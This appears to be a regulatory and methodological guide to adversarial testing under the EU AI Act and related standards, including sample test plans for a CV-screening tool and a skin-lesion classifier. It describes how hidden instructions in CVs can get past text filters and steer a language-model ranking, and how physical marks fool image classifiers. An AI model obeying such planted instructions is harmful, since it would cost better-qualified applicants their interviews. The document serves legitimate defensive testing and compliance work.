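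## What EU law already asks for in attack testing before sale

Article 15 of the AI Act requires the maker of the lesion device and the seller of the CV tool to reach an appropriate level of resistance to attack, but it does not specify how to check that they have. The Act clearly requires them to test their products before sale, but it is less clear whether they must test by attacking them, because no provision on high-risk systems contains the term "adversarial testing". That depends on how one reads the general testing duty in Article 9.

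The most defensible reading is that providers must test against attacks that are a realistic risk for their product, but can choose the method and the pass mark. No court has ruled on this, because the duties do not yet apply. The Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which could settle the question before a court does.

### The testing duty in Article 9

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Paragraphs 6 to 8 cover testing.

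Paragraph 6 requires providers to test their systems to find the most suitable measures against the risks they have identified. The tests must also ensure that a system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the requirements in the same section of the Act (Articles 8 to 15), which include cybersecurity.

Paragraph 7 allows providers to test in real-world conditions. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended this option to medical devices and other products in Section A of Annex I. Attack tests will seldom require real-world conditions. The seller of the CV tool can write its own CVs and hide instructions in them, while in a trial with real applicants somebody could lose an interview. A company without security staff might find a regulatory sandbox more useful. This is a controlled setting in which a national authority supervises development and testing before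 sale. Each member state must have at least one in operation by 2 August 2027.

Paragraph 8 requires providers to test at suitable points during development, and in any event before they place the system on the market. They must measure the results against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand and that suit the system's intended purpose. For the CV tool, the metric might be the share of planted instructions that move an applicant into the top ten, and the threshold would be the highest share the seller will accept. A probabilistic threshold suits this kind of test because a language model may follow a planted instruction on one run and ignore it on the next.

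The provider has to define the threshold before testing, so it cannot run the test and then declare any result good enough. But the Act does not specify a number. The seller could set its limit at 30% and pass its own test, and an authority would then have to argue that this limit does not suit a tool that ranks job applicants.

### Does "testing" include attacking?

The argument that attack testing is compulsory rests mainly on paragraph 6. If testing must ensure that a system complies with Article 15, and Article 15 requires resistance to evasion, poisoning and confidentiality attacks, then the provider has to test whether the system resists them. A provider that measured only ordinary accuracy would have no test result on cybersecurity.

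Article 13, on transparency, supports this reading because it requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider has tested and validated the system. An employer that buys the CV tool should therefore find the tested level of cybersecurity in the instructions, and the seller could not honestly state that level without testing.

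Other parts of the Act point towards a looser reading, under which providers must test their systems but may decide for themselves whether to attack them:

- Article 55 expressly requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Lawmakers evidently knew the term and did not use it in Article 9.
- Article 15(5) requires measures against the listed attacks only "where appropriate".
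- Testing cannot literally ensure compliance with everything in Articles 8 to 15. Article 11, for instance, requires technical documentation, and nobody can check that by running the system. So paragraph 6 may only mean that providers must test where testing is a useful way to check a requirement.

The testing duty in Article 9 has to cover high-risk systems that contain no trained model as well as neural networks. The list of system types that the European Parliament and Council drew up for notified bodies includes symbolic AI and expert systems, which follow rules that people wrote. This range is enough to justify general wording in Article 9, so the contrast with Article 55 is weaker than it looks.

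The argument from documentation is better, but it shows only that some requirements need a different kind of check. Attacking a system is often the only good way to test its resistance to attack, because neither a code review nor a mathematical proof can establish it. For example, a seller that claims its CV-screening tool ignores planted instructions can support the claim only by planting some and checking whether the tool follows them.

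A design review can replace an attack test if the design removes the access the attack needs. For instance, if nobody can alter the lesion device's image files, the maker does not have to test for tiny pixel changes, but it does need conventional security testers to confirm that the files can't be altered. It would still have to test for marks on the skin.

On this view, the risk analysis largely decides which attacks the provider has to test. Article 9 covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, but only as far as the provider can reasonably reduce them through design, development or technical information. Applicants already hide text in their CVs, so the seller of the CV tool could hardly call that attack unforeseeable. The maker of the lesion device could more plausibly argue that a deliberate backdoor in its downloaded image network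 is unlikely, but it would have to do so in writing. Disputes will probably be more about whether a provider was right to leave an attack out of its risk analysis than about whether a duty to test exists.

### What the provider has to write down

Providers must have their technical documentation ready before sale. Annex IV requires it to include the testing procedures, the data used, the metrics for accuracy, robustness and the other requirements, the test logs, and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. A separate item covers the cybersecurity measures in place. The testing item already covers metrics for every requirement in the section, including cybersecurity, so the fact that the cybersecurity item mentions measures and not tests gives little support to the looser reading.

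Because the rule covers "all" test reports, a seller that ran five attack tests and failed four cannot file only the fifth report. The rule could also discourage a nervous company from testing widely, because an attack it never tried leaves no report for an inspector to read. The duty to document the risk analysis limits this effect, since the company would have to explain why it considered the attack irrelevant.

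Annex IV also requires the provider to explain why its metrics suit the system. The maker of the lesion device would struggle to justify reporting only overall accuracy under attack, which can hide missed melanomas. A provider that has not applied harmonised standards must describe in detail how it met each requirement.

Under the amended Article 11, small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may provide this information on a simplified form. A typical user would be a start-up selling a CV tool. The Commission must draw up the form, and notified bodies must accept it. The documentation must still show that the system complies, but how much these companies report about attack testing may depend largely on how much space the form gives it.

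Article 17 also requires the provider's quality management system to set out which tests the company runs before, during and after development, and how often. In June 2026 the standards bodies approved EN 18286, which covers these quality management systems and was the first European standard approved in support of the AI Act. According to CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, it also addresses cybersecurity.

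### Who checks before sale

Nobody outside the company has to review the CV tool's tests before it goes on sale. For most areas in Annex III, including employment, Article 43 requires the internal control procedure set out in Annex VI. The seller checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that its technical documentation shows the tool complies, and that its development process and plans for monitoring after sale match that documentation. Annex VI does not require any new tests at this stage. The seller also decides whether its earlier tests were good enough, even if it planted only clumsy instructions.

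Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones, such as remote face recognition, can require a notified body. Their providers may use internal control instead only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications in full. The delay in the standards therefore matters more to these providers than to the seller of the CV tool, which may assess its own tool with or without them.

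The European Parliament and Council also made the Commission's AI Office responsible for some tests before sale, mainly where one company or group developed both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it. The AI Office must entrust these tests to notified bodies, and the provider pays. But the rule applies only to systems that already need an outside assessment. If the developer of the language model sold its own hiring tool, it would do the assessment itself.

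The lesion device does need an outside assessment, for which Article 43 gives the notified body several of the powers in Annex VII. The notified body examines the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. It may require the maker to provide more evidence or run more tests. If the maker's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must run adequate tests itself.

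The notified body can obtain the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking and found them insufficient. Providers have good reason to want this restriction, since the parameters may be the most valuable thing they own, but it complicates attack testing. White-box tests can reveal weaknesses that black-box queries miss, so the notified body might need the model to discover that the provider's tests were too weak. It can partly solve this problem by ordering the provider to run white-box tests and report the results, but it would then rely on the provider to attack its own product seriously.

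The 2026 amendments also brought in the parts of Annex VII on assessing and auditing the quality management system. During those audits, a notified body may run additional tests on systems for which it has issued a certificate under the AI Act. The lesion device gets its certificate under device law, so this power to test may not cover it.

Notified bodies need staff with the right skills to use these powers well. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, notified bodies for medical devices and other Annex I products may assess AI requirements under their existing status, provided that someone has checked their independence and competence against the AI Act's criteria. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties apply to the lesion device. The application uses a new list of codes that sorts expertise by product law and by technology. The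 list has one code for systems that process images and video and another for generative AI, but none for attack testing. A notified body could therefore have excellent specialists in medical imaging but nobody who has ever built an adversarial example, and its scope of designation would not show this.

### The draft standard on cybersecurity

Providers looking for what counts as a sufficient attack test will eventually turn to prEN 18282, CEN and CENELEC's draft *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). The draft is not currently binding and may still change.

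The German edition, DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), was open to public comment until 15 July 2026. The standards bodies do not seem to have published the result yet. An undated list on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, shows the draft as under development and EN 18286 as already finished. In June, the catalogue entry for CEN and CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* listed a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027.

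Comments on the draft may not change the first edition. To speed up their AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let a draft skip the usual formal vote if it passes its enquiry vote, and to have the technical committee deal with the comments in the next version. If that happens here, a weakness reviewers found in the testing clause this summer could remain in the standard providers use in December 2027.

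After publication, the standard would still need to be cited in the Official Journal to have legal effect. The European Commission first reviews whether a finished standard accurately reflects the Act, and only then submits it for citation, which triggers the presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this in practice shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who have to show that the product does not comply. Providers can still ignore the standard and demonstrate compliance another way.

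The presumption would also leave out the testing duty in Article 9, because CEN and CENELEC wrote prEN 18282 to support Article 15(5). A different draft, prEN 18228, is meant to provide the detail for Article 9. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the drafters finished prEN 18228 in December and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope before the public enquiry. It reached the enquiry stage in May 2026 as CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). A provider that wants the presumption for both articles will probably have to follow both standards.

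#### From circumstances to tests

Under prEN 18282, the provider starts by examining the product and its surroundings, and works towards tests from there. The main clauses follow this order, here with the CV tool as an illustration:

| Clause | Step | What the seller of the CV tool might record |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Relevant circumstances | Strangers upload PDFs, and recruiters act on the ranking |
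| 7 | AI-specific vulnerabilities | The model cannot reliably tell instructions from documents |
| 8 | Threats | Applicants plant instructions in their CVs |
| 9 | Risks | Better-qualified people lose interviews |
| 10 | Measures | Software removes text that a reader cannot see |
| 11 | Verification and testing | Testers submit CVs with planted lines |
| 12 | Documentation | The seller files the results |

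The draft's results feed into the risk management process that Article 9 requires, and the draft does not set up a separate one. This fits the reading that what the provider has to test depends on the risk analysis.

Clause 10 of the draft sorts measures into those that prevent, detect, respond to, resolve or control an attack. Control measures limit the consequences of an attack over time and can be organisational as well as technical. Having recruiters read the full CVs could therefore count as a control, though the wording of Article 15(5) does not clearly cover it. Given this range of measures, a provider may have to test more than the model. If it relies on software that flags invisible text, for example, it needs to know how often applicants can get such text past the software.

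Article 15 lists "model flaws" without explaining the term. CEN and CENELEC define a model flaw as an exploited weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation, and they count system prompts and integration settings as configuration. The way the CV tool sends the scoring instructions and the applicant's text to the model together could therefore be a model flaw, even though the language model's developer had no part in it. The draft also covers attacks in which someone hides malicious code in a model file, and the code runs when a user loads the file. The maker of the lesion device would want to rule this out before opening the network it downloaded.

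#### The clause on testing

The front matter and most of the definitions are free to read, but the testing clause is part of the paid text, which costs from about €150 at DIN, the German standards body. The headings of clause 11 cover poisoning resistance, adversarial testing, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and composite and red-team testing. The headings under adversarial testing include identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. Another heading covers life cycle triggers, and the last covers acceptance criteria.

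The list suggests that experts in the field regard attack testing as a normal part of complying with Article 15. It does not prove that the law requires such testing, because a standard describes one accepted way to comply and can go beyond the legal minimum.

Clause 11 begins on page 36 of the draft and clause 12 on page 39, which leaves little room for the details that will determine how demanding clause 11 is. The acceptance criteria share a page with several other headings, so there is little space for numerical limits for different attacks and products. According to the scope statement, the draft will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is good enough. Given the limited space, these are more likely to be rules for how a provider sets and justifies its own limits than pass marks that a notified body could look up.

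Prompt injection, the CV tool's main problem, gets little space of its own. It has two careful definitions, but clause 11 has no heading for it. Clause 10 covers threats to generative AI under one heading, in at most about a page, while data poisoning and evasion each have their own set of measures. The general rules on adversarial testing may well apply to planted instructions, but the seller of a tool built on a language model will probably find less specific guidance here than the maker of an image classifier.

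Two principles in the introduction limit what anyone can demand under the standard. The first is that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and the measures do not guarantee protection against every possible attack, so a notified body could not fail the lesion device merely because a determined tester eventually broke it. The second is that a provider may use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as it justifies them in the technical documentation.

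That exception could be sensible, or it could let sellers avoid the rule altogether. Finding an unknown backdoor in a downloaded network is difficult even for specialists, and a maker might reasonably retrain the network on its own data and explain why. Planting a hidden line in a CV takes a few minutes, so a seller who called that unattainable would not be credible. But for the CV tool, nobody has to read the justification before sale.

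### ETSI's standard for models and systems

ETSI, another European standards body, has already finished EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026). It covers both models and systems, except systems that academics build purely for research and never deploy.

According to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, EN 304 223 requires security testing before release and expects the operator of a system to test it again before deployment. The tests include manipulation and attempts to extract sensitive information from the model's outputs. The standard encourages the use of independent testers with relevant skills but does not seem to require them. HackerOne sells red-teaming, so it has an interest in strict testing rules that may affect its account of the standard.

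These provisions of EN 304 223 cover organisations that the AI Act's testing duties do not. A laboratory that sells only the parameters of a lesion classifier has no cybersecurity duty under the AI Act, but under EN 304 223 it would test the classifier before releasing it. An employer, if it counts as the operator, would test the CV tool's defences before using the tool on applicants, whereas under the AI Act employers mainly have to follow the seller's instructions.

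However, EN 304 223 is not one of the harmonised standards that the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write for the AI Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. It could still help a provider argue that its tests reflect the state of the art, particularly while prEN 18282 is unfinished.

Testers can find methods in an older, non-binding technical report, ETSI's *Security Testing of AI*. It lists ways to attack image models, including several that need no knowledge of the model, and discusses how to judge whether a set of tests is adequate.

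### Security tests under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is binding, and its wording on tests is plainer than the AI Act's. Annex I requires manufacturers of hardware and software products to test and review their products' security effectively and regularly, both when they place a product on the market and throughout its support period. The technical documentation must include reports of the tests they ran to verify that the product complies. Products must also reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that this requirement applies.

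The main duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's high-risk duties begin to apply to the CV tool. If the seller supplies the tool as a program that employers install, both laws will cover it.

The Cyber Resilience Act does not specify attacks on AI models when it describes these tests. But a recital of the AI Act says that the risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act should consider AI-specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks. For a high-risk AI system, scanning the code for known bugs and checking password handling would therefore not be enough.

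The act is less clear about a model on its own. It covers software sold separately, but it defines software as computer code, and a file of parameters consists of numbers. A supplier who packages the model with a program to run it would find it harder to argue that the definition doesn't apply.

The binding force of these documents differs considerably:

| Document | Attack testing before sale | Whom it binds |
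|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Testing is compulsory, and attack testing follows where attacks are a relevant risk | Providers of high-risk systems |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Adversarial testing for systemic risks | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Effective and regular security tests | Manufacturers of hardware and software products, except medical devices and other excluded goods |
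| prEN 18282 | A testing clause that covers the main attacks | Nobody; after citation in the Official Journal, it would help providers who follow it |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security tests before release and before deployment | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |

Contracts may be important for the CV tool because no outside body has to examine it before sale. A large employer could refuse to buy the tool unless the seller follows EN 304 223 and shares its prompt-injection test results. The seller could ask the language model's developer for similar evidence in the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires. A small employer buying an off-the-shelf tool is less likely to get such terms and will have to rely on the seller's instructions for use.

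## Planning an attack test and setting its pass mark

If an employer asks how well the CV tool resists prompt injection, the seller might say only that 0.5% of attacks succeeded. The employer can't judge that figure without knowing which parts of the tool the testers attacked, what they tried, how much they could see and what they counted as a success. The seller should settle these points in writing before testing starts. Article 9 of the AI Act already requires the seller to define metrics and thresholds beforehand, and anyone who writes the plan after seeing the results can easily make it fit those results.

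*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes red-teaming of generative AI as fragmented, with few standard methods. It relays recommendations that testers replace ad-hoc prompting with formal threat models and fixed stages, as in conventional security testing. Testers should also, under these recommendations, communicate better with the system's owners so that somebody acts on the findings.

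The plan can start from the claim that the test should support. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) requires such a claim to name the thing under test, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions, and the criterion for an acceptable result. "The CV tool resists prompt injection" is too vague to test. A better claim, which a test could show to be false, is that a hidden command lifts an applicant into the top ten in fewer than 1% of cases where the same CV would have ranked lower without it.

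### Deciding what to attack

The provider can test the model, the whole system or both, and the results can differ widely. Suppose the language model in the CV tool obeys every hidden command it receives. The seller then changes the tool so that it takes a picture of each page and reads the text from the picture. White text on a white background no longer reaches the model. A test of the model alone would still show every attack succeeding, but the same attack on the finished tool would fail. An applicant could still get a hidden command through by using pale grey print that the software can read but a recruiter overlooks.

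A component can also make a sound model unsafe. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) shows that attackers can extract private information at much higher rates by using the parts around a model than by attacking the model alone. For example, a developer might add a filter that blocks any reply copied from the training data. If an attacker gets the model to repeat a passage and sees the filter block it, the attacker learns that the passage was in the training data. In a CV tool fine-tuned on old applications, such a filter could confirm that a particular person once applied. The paper also shows that removing duplicate records, which developers do partly to improve privacy, can make privacy worse.

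A product should pass or fail based on a test of the whole system. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) matches the Act's requirements to practical checks and assigns red-teaming to the final product and the company's processes, but not to the model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that current red-teaming instead concentrates on flaws in individual models and overlooks how models, users and their surroundings interact.

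Model tests are still worth running because they are quick. A computer can try thousands of altered image files on the lesion classifier overnight, whereas a test of the complete device needs someone to make a mark, place it next to a mole and take a photograph. The maker can try many attacks on the classifier first, then repeat the strongest ones on the device and apply the pass mark to those results.

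*Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) describes five layers where the provider of a product built on a language model can place safeguards. In the CV tool, these would be the upload page, the software that extracts and filters text, the language model, any check on the scores, and the recruiter who uses the ranking. The recruiter is the hardest layer to include in a test. If the seller counts on recruiters to notice manipulated CVs, it has to test whether they do. It is simpler to measure an attack's success in the ranking and treat an attentive recruiter as an extra margin of safety.

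### Describing the attacker

The threat model states what the attacker wants, what they know, how many attempts they get and what they can reach physically or digitally. It also determines what the measured attack success rate means. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats that rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which attack goals the testers draw from and the conditions they work under. If two sellers define these differently, comparing their rates is like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

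The same test can give different success rates depending on how testers define success. Suppose testers hide commands in 300 CVs, and 40 of the applicants rise by at least one place in the ranking, but only 6 enter the top ten. The success rate is 13% if any rise counts as success, and 2% if only entering the top ten counts. The second definition is better if recruiters invite only the top ten.

The number of attempts allowed in a test is easy to get wrong. For CV screening, the plan should allow one submission for each job, because applicants usually send only one. It should also allow unlimited rehearsal elsewhere, because applicants can practise at home on any public language model and share tricks that work. Whether one success in several tries counts as a success also matters, because language models vary from run to run. For the lesion device, an attacker who buys a second-hand unit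 can photograph the same mole all day. A black-box attack usually needs no more than 1,000 queries, but a tester who stops after 50 may give up long before a patient attacker would.

What an attacker can access determines which attacks belong in the test. The applicant controls only a PDF. Someone attacking the lesion device may be able to mark the skin or put a sticker on the lens, but perhaps not alter the image file.

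*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) divides the same problem into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The provider first decides which aspect of performance must stay stable, then which disturbances it must withstand. Both answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model. The paper compares two studies of medical image classifiers. One team, working on kidney cancer in tissue slides, ran six attack methods at three strengths each. The other, working on signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, trained its model on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and checked whether it still worked on American ones, without running any attacks.

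Tamponi and colleagues conclude that small differences in setting call for very different tests. Their comparison is weaker evidence than they suggest, because it shows only what two research teams chose to study. An X-ray classifier could also have attackers, such as people who need a clear result for a visa. A provider that leaves attacks out of its plan should be able to explain why nobody would try them, and the lack of attack tests in similar studies is not a good reason.

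### How much the tester may see

White-box testing usually finds more weaknesses than black-box testing. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers that a tester could change. Gradients show a white-box tester the effect of all of them in one pass, while a black-box tester needs many queries. When a black-box attack fails, the model may be resistant, or the tester may have run out of queries. Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add that white-box access lets auditors interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it. They also recommend "outside-the-box" access to documentation, code, data and the developer's own test results, which helps testers decide where to look.

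*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access. Black-box testing works for any kind of model, and the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. This is an advantage over white-box testing, which may find attacks that no outsider could have found. However, the results reflect practice only if the tester queries the actual product with its normal settings, and only for the inputs tried.

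The maker of the lesion device owns its classifier, so it has little excuse for skipping white-box tests. The seller of the CV tool is in a weaker position because, as Momcilovic and colleagues point out, companies that build on another developer's language model have only black-box or limited access in practice. The developer has commercial and security reasons to keep the parameters private.

The seller's testers can still read all of its code and scoring instructions, even though they can only query the language model. They can also develop attacks on an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, and try them on the product, though an attack that fails to transfer proves little. The seller can also use the written agreement under Article 25(4) to ask the developer to run white-box tests with the tool's own instructions. Testers should report their level of access next to the result,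 because Casper and colleagues consider an audit impossible to interpret properly without it.

### Choosing the tester

The provider's own staff know the product best and can test every new version, but they may be reluctant to break something their colleagues are about to launch. A contractor brings specialist skills and is less attached to the product. But the provider still picks and pays the contractor, and could hire a gentler one next time. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore want the audit to state who selected and funded the auditor, and whether the auditor helped to develop or operate the system.

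A notified body is more independent than either, but it examines only the lesion device and usually comes in when the design is finished. It also can't sensibly plan the maker's test and then judge it. The maker could instead show the notified body the plan before testing begins. If the body objects to the attacks or the pass mark, the maker can then change them without having to run a second round of tests.

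Staff can reasonably run routine tests during development, with a contractor running the test that determines whether the product can go on sale. Majumdar and colleagues recommend teams with a mix of skills, and both examples need people with expertise outside attack testing. A dermatologist has to confirm that a doctor would still recognise the melanoma next to the tester's mark. A recruiter can judge whether a manipulated CV looks odd enough for someone to notice.

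### Setting the pass mark

The pass mark should depend on how much harm a successful attack would cause and how often people are likely to try one. Suppose the CV tool processes a million CVs a year. The count by Duke University and its partners found hidden commands in at most about one CV in a thousand, which would mean up to about 1,000 attempts a year. If 30% of them succeeded, applicants would manipulate up to 300 rankings a year, compared with up to 10 if 1% succeeded. Each time, a better-qualified person may lose an interview. The gap is probably wider, because more applicants would copy a trick that works nearly a third of the time.

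Nobody can make the same calculation for the lesion device, because there are no figures on how often people attack such devices. But a single successful attack could lead to a patient's death, and some of the marks that would fool the device could also occur by accident, for instance when a doctor draws around a mole with a pen. Both are reasons for a strict limit even if deliberate attacks are rare. The limit should apply to missed melanomas rather than overall accuracy, and it should count only melanomas that the device detects without the attack, so that ordinary errors don't inflate the figure.

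A pass mark for attacks should be paired with a limit on how much worse the system may perform in ordinary use. A CV tool that rejects every unusual PDF would do very well against injection attacks but would treat many honest applicants unfairly. Owotogbe and colleagues ask auditors to compare accuracy, fairness and other properties before and after a provider adds a protection.

Providers would probably prefer to look up the pass mark. Tamponi and colleagues found in November 2025 that the planned robustness standards were too general to supply one, although the Commission had asked the standards bodies for at least a range of technical options. They propose adding standards for particular fields, supported by a repository of good practice to which providers can contribute. The draft cybersecurity standard of May 2026 probably doesn't fill this gap. A repository would let providers see what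 limits others use, but someone would have to check the entries, because every contributor has an interest in lenient limits.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

If testers attack the CV tool 300 times and never succeed, the true success rate may still be above zero. Write $p$ for the true chance that one attack succeeds. If the trials are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

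$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

If no attack succeeds in about 300 trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. If the rate were higher, they would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes. For any test without a success, dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

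| Trials | Successes | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

A small test can also fail a good tool. If the tool's true attack success rate is 0.1%, a tenth of a 1% limit, it has a 26% chance of failing a 300-trial test that allows no successes. The seller can reduce this risk with a larger test. With 473 trials and one success allowed, the upper bound on the rate is still just under 1%, but the same tool fails only about 8% of the time.

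The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but in attack tests they often are not. Suppose the testers write 30 commands and hide each in ten CVs. If success depends almost entirely on the wording, the 300 trials count as only about 30, and the upper bound is closer to 9.5% than to 1%.

The other, more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to attacks like the ones the testers sampled, while a real attacker looks for the best attack. If five of 1,000 possible wordings always work and the rest never do, a tester who picks a wording at random for each of 300 trials has a 22% chance of missing all five and so reporting a success rate below 1%. An applicant who finds one of the five will succeed every time, as will anyone they share it with.

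*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), an independent researcher's review, summarises experiments in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 image classifiers against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average results had improved.

The plan can deal with this by separating the search for an attack from the count of its successes. Testers first spend a fixed time looking for the strongest attack. They then count how often it succeeds on fresh examples, because they may have tuned it to the first ones. The resulting bound applies to the best attack these testers found in that time. A more skilled attacker might do better, but the bound is much closer to the real threat than an average over random attempts.

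### Signs of a poor plan

An inspector or a customer can spot some bad tests from the paperwork. One sign is a pass mark that has no date or sits just above the result, such as a limit of 7.5% and a measured rate of 7.4%. A seller can also fit the result to the limit by repeating the test. An attack tool with a true success rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of failing in all 300 trials, but if the seller runs the whole test ten times, the chance of at least one run with no successful attacks is about 40%. The technical documentation should include the reports on all ten runs.

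Weak attacks are harder to spot because they make the model look robust. Talluri also describes work by Croce and Hein, who re-tested more than 50 models with a stronger set of attacks. In all but one case, the models were less robust than their developers had claimed, often by more than ten percentage points. The plan should therefore specify the attacks and how the testers will adapt them to the product's defences. It should also include a control, in which the testers first try the attacks on a version without the defences. If the attacks fail there too, their failure on the protected version is not evidence that the defences work.

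The test copy may also differ from the product. The seller of the CV tool might test one version of the language model and sell another, or use shorter scoring instructions in the test. The device maker might feed clean image files straight into the classifier, although the real device resizes photographs first. Chouldechova and colleagues include the system prompt and the output randomness setting among the details that define the system under test. If a report omits these details, readers can't tell whether the result applies to the product on sale.

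### What practitioners want from an audit

Owotogbe and colleagues tried to establish what a robustness audit of any system should cover. They screened 2,890 publications, kept 74 and derived 43 requirements from them, including a defined scope, an access policy and independent review. In July and August 2026 they surveyed people with relevant experience, whom they found through GitHub and LinkedIn. Of 1,720 people invited, 143 replied (8.3%), and 128 gave usable answers. Respondents agreed or strongly agreed in 81.2% of their ratings, and no requirement got less than 72% agreement.

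As the researchers stress, the study measured agreement and did not test whether audits that follow the list find more weaknesses. The agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because about 40% of the respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and only 17% were in Europe. Some items were also easy to agree with, since few people would disagree that an audit should check the quality of its data. Independent review, which costs money and can delay a launch, got 76% support, just above the 75% the researchers required to call an item "strongly supported".

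The most useful result for the CV tool came from the written comments. Two respondents pointed out that the list left out components from outside suppliers, such as rented language models. The researchers added a 44th requirement, which nobody has rated. It requires auditors to identify these components, assess how a failure or change in them could affect the system, and state how a lack of access limits the conclusion. The full list works well as a check for gaps in a plan. The researchers suggest testing whether it improves audits by having several auditors assess the same system and comparing their work with audits done without the list.

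### Two example plans

The limits in these plans are illustrations. The first plan is for the CV-screening tool.

| Item | Plan for the CV-screening tool |
|---|---|
| Claim | A planted command lifts an applicant into the top ten in fewer than 1% of cases where the same CV without it would rank lower |
| Boundary | The whole tool as sold: upload page, PDF reader, text filter, scoring instructions, language model and ranking, with version numbers |
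| Attacker's goal | An interview |
| Attacker's knowledge | The job advert and tricks from the internet, but not the scoring instructions |
| Attempts | One submission per job, with unlimited rehearsal on public models |
| Reach | The contents of the PDF |
| Tester's access | Full access to the seller's code and instructions; queries only for the language model |
| Tester | A contractor with experience of prompt injection, whom the seller selects and pays; the report states this |
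| Search | Ten working days on white text, tiny print, pale print and text inside images |
| Control | The strongest attack must work on most CVs when the text filter is off |
| Count | 473 new invented CVs, each for a different job advert, with the strongest attack in each |
| Pass mark | At most one success, which puts the upper bound just under 1% |
| Reason for the limit | About ten manipulated rankings per million CVs, if one CV in a thousand contains a command |
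| Limit for ordinary use | The filter removes visible text from at most 3 of 300 honest CVs |
| Separate count | Hidden lists of invented skills, because applicants use these most |
| Not covered | Leaks of old applications; later versions of the language model |

The plan for the lesion device allows more successful attacks because the test is physical and each trial takes longer. Testers can't experiment on patients who need treatment, so they use life-size prints.

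| Item | Plan for the skin-lesion device |
|---|---|
| Claim | A mark beside a melanoma makes the device miss fewer than 3% of the melanomas it would otherwise refer |
| Boundary | The whole device: camera, resizing software, classifier and referral threshold |
| Attacker's goal | A melanoma that the device scores as harmless |
| Attacker's knowledge | The public image network that the maker started from |
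| Attempts | 1,000 photographs on a second-hand device |
| Reach | The skin and the lens; a separate security test confirms that nobody can alter the image files |
| Tester's access | White-box for the search, the finished device for the count |
| Tester | The maker's staff for the search and an outside laboratory for the count; the notified body sees the plan first |
| Search | Four weeks on pen marks, stickers and lens stickers, starting on the classifier alone |
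| Control | The strongest mark must fool an unprotected version of the classifier |
| Count | Prints of melanomas from 300 patients, all of which the device refers when there is no mark; a dermatologist confirms that each melanoma is still recognisable with the mark |
| Pass mark | At most three misses, which puts the upper bound at 2.6% |
| Reason for the limit | A missed melanoma can be fatal, and similar marks can occur by accident |
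| Limit for ordinary use | The share of harmless moles that the device refers rises by at most two percentage points |
| Check on the method | Testers put the same marks on volunteers' skin to see whether the camera records them as it does on prints |
| Not covered | Backdoors in the downloaded network; theft of the classifier |

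## Testing classifiers against manipulated inputs

In the plan for the skin-lesion device, the tester first searches for the strongest attack on the classifier alone, with access to its parameters. Researchers have developed good methods for this search, but these methods mostly look for tiny changes to the pixels of a stored image. The results show how fragile a classifier is but are less useful for predicting what somebody could do to the finished device with a pen or a sticker, so the tester also has to adapt the methods to attacks that people could carry out in practice.

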